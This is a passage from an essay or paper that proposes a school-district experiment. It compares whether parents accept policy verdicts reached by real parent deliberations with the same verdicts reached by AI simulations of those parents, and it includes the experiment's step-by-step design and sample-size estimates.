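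### Coming closer to the running case

All of these processes involved living people or asked about an imaginary society, and the longest took months. Their conclusions were already familiar somewhere, so Canadians could look at New Zealand's voting system, and the Irish could look at countries where abortion was legal. But the parents would have no example of a country without schools.

An experiment could remove some of these differences. The design suggested below uses a question small enough that a school district could act on the answer and later reverse its decision.

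1. The district asks parents whether they would agree to try, for one term, whatever a deliberation recommends about matters such as homework, marks and the length of the school day. Their answers measure advance consent.
2. Two hundred parents deliberate for a year on twenty such questions, without publishing anything. Engineers build a simulated counterpart of each parent and run the same deliberation in an afternoon.
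3. The researchers keep only the questions on which the real and simulated groups reached the same verdict, and on which that verdict contradicts what most parents thought at the start.
4. They announce one of these verdicts to the remaining parents without warning. Half hear that other parents reached it, and half hear that a simulation did. Both accounts are true.
5. Within each half, a third of the parents get only the verdict, a third also get the reasons that both groups gave, and a third work through a shortened deliberation over ten Saturdays.
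6. The parents say whether they agree with the verdict and, separately, whether the district has the right to act on it. They then decide whether their own child will take part in the trial. The researchers repeat the questions ten months later, because the effects of persuasion by AI had mostly faded by then in the political experiments.
7. Another two hundred parents, who have not heard the verdict, deliberate for a year themselves.

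The two questions in the sixth step measure agreement and perceived legitimacy separately, which the referendums could not do. Asking parents to commit their own child would show whether they meant what they said. Only the last group could show acceptance after reflection, and it would also test whether the simulation had predicted real deliberation or had matched one group by luck.

The researchers would need about 390 parents for each of the six combinations of source and explanation, or 2,340 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent acceptance. They should probably start with twice as many, since many will stop answering within ten months.

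A year of argument about homework is still far from a thousand years of argument about schools. The researchers could get some idea of the effect of distance by comparing acceptance of verdicts on which a fifth of the deliberators had changed their minds with acceptance of those on which three-fifths had. If acceptance were much lower in the second group, the operators would have reason to expect very little of it in the running case. If parents accepted a verdict from other parents but refused the same verdict, with the same reasons, from a simulation, a better explanation would probably not be enough to persuade them.
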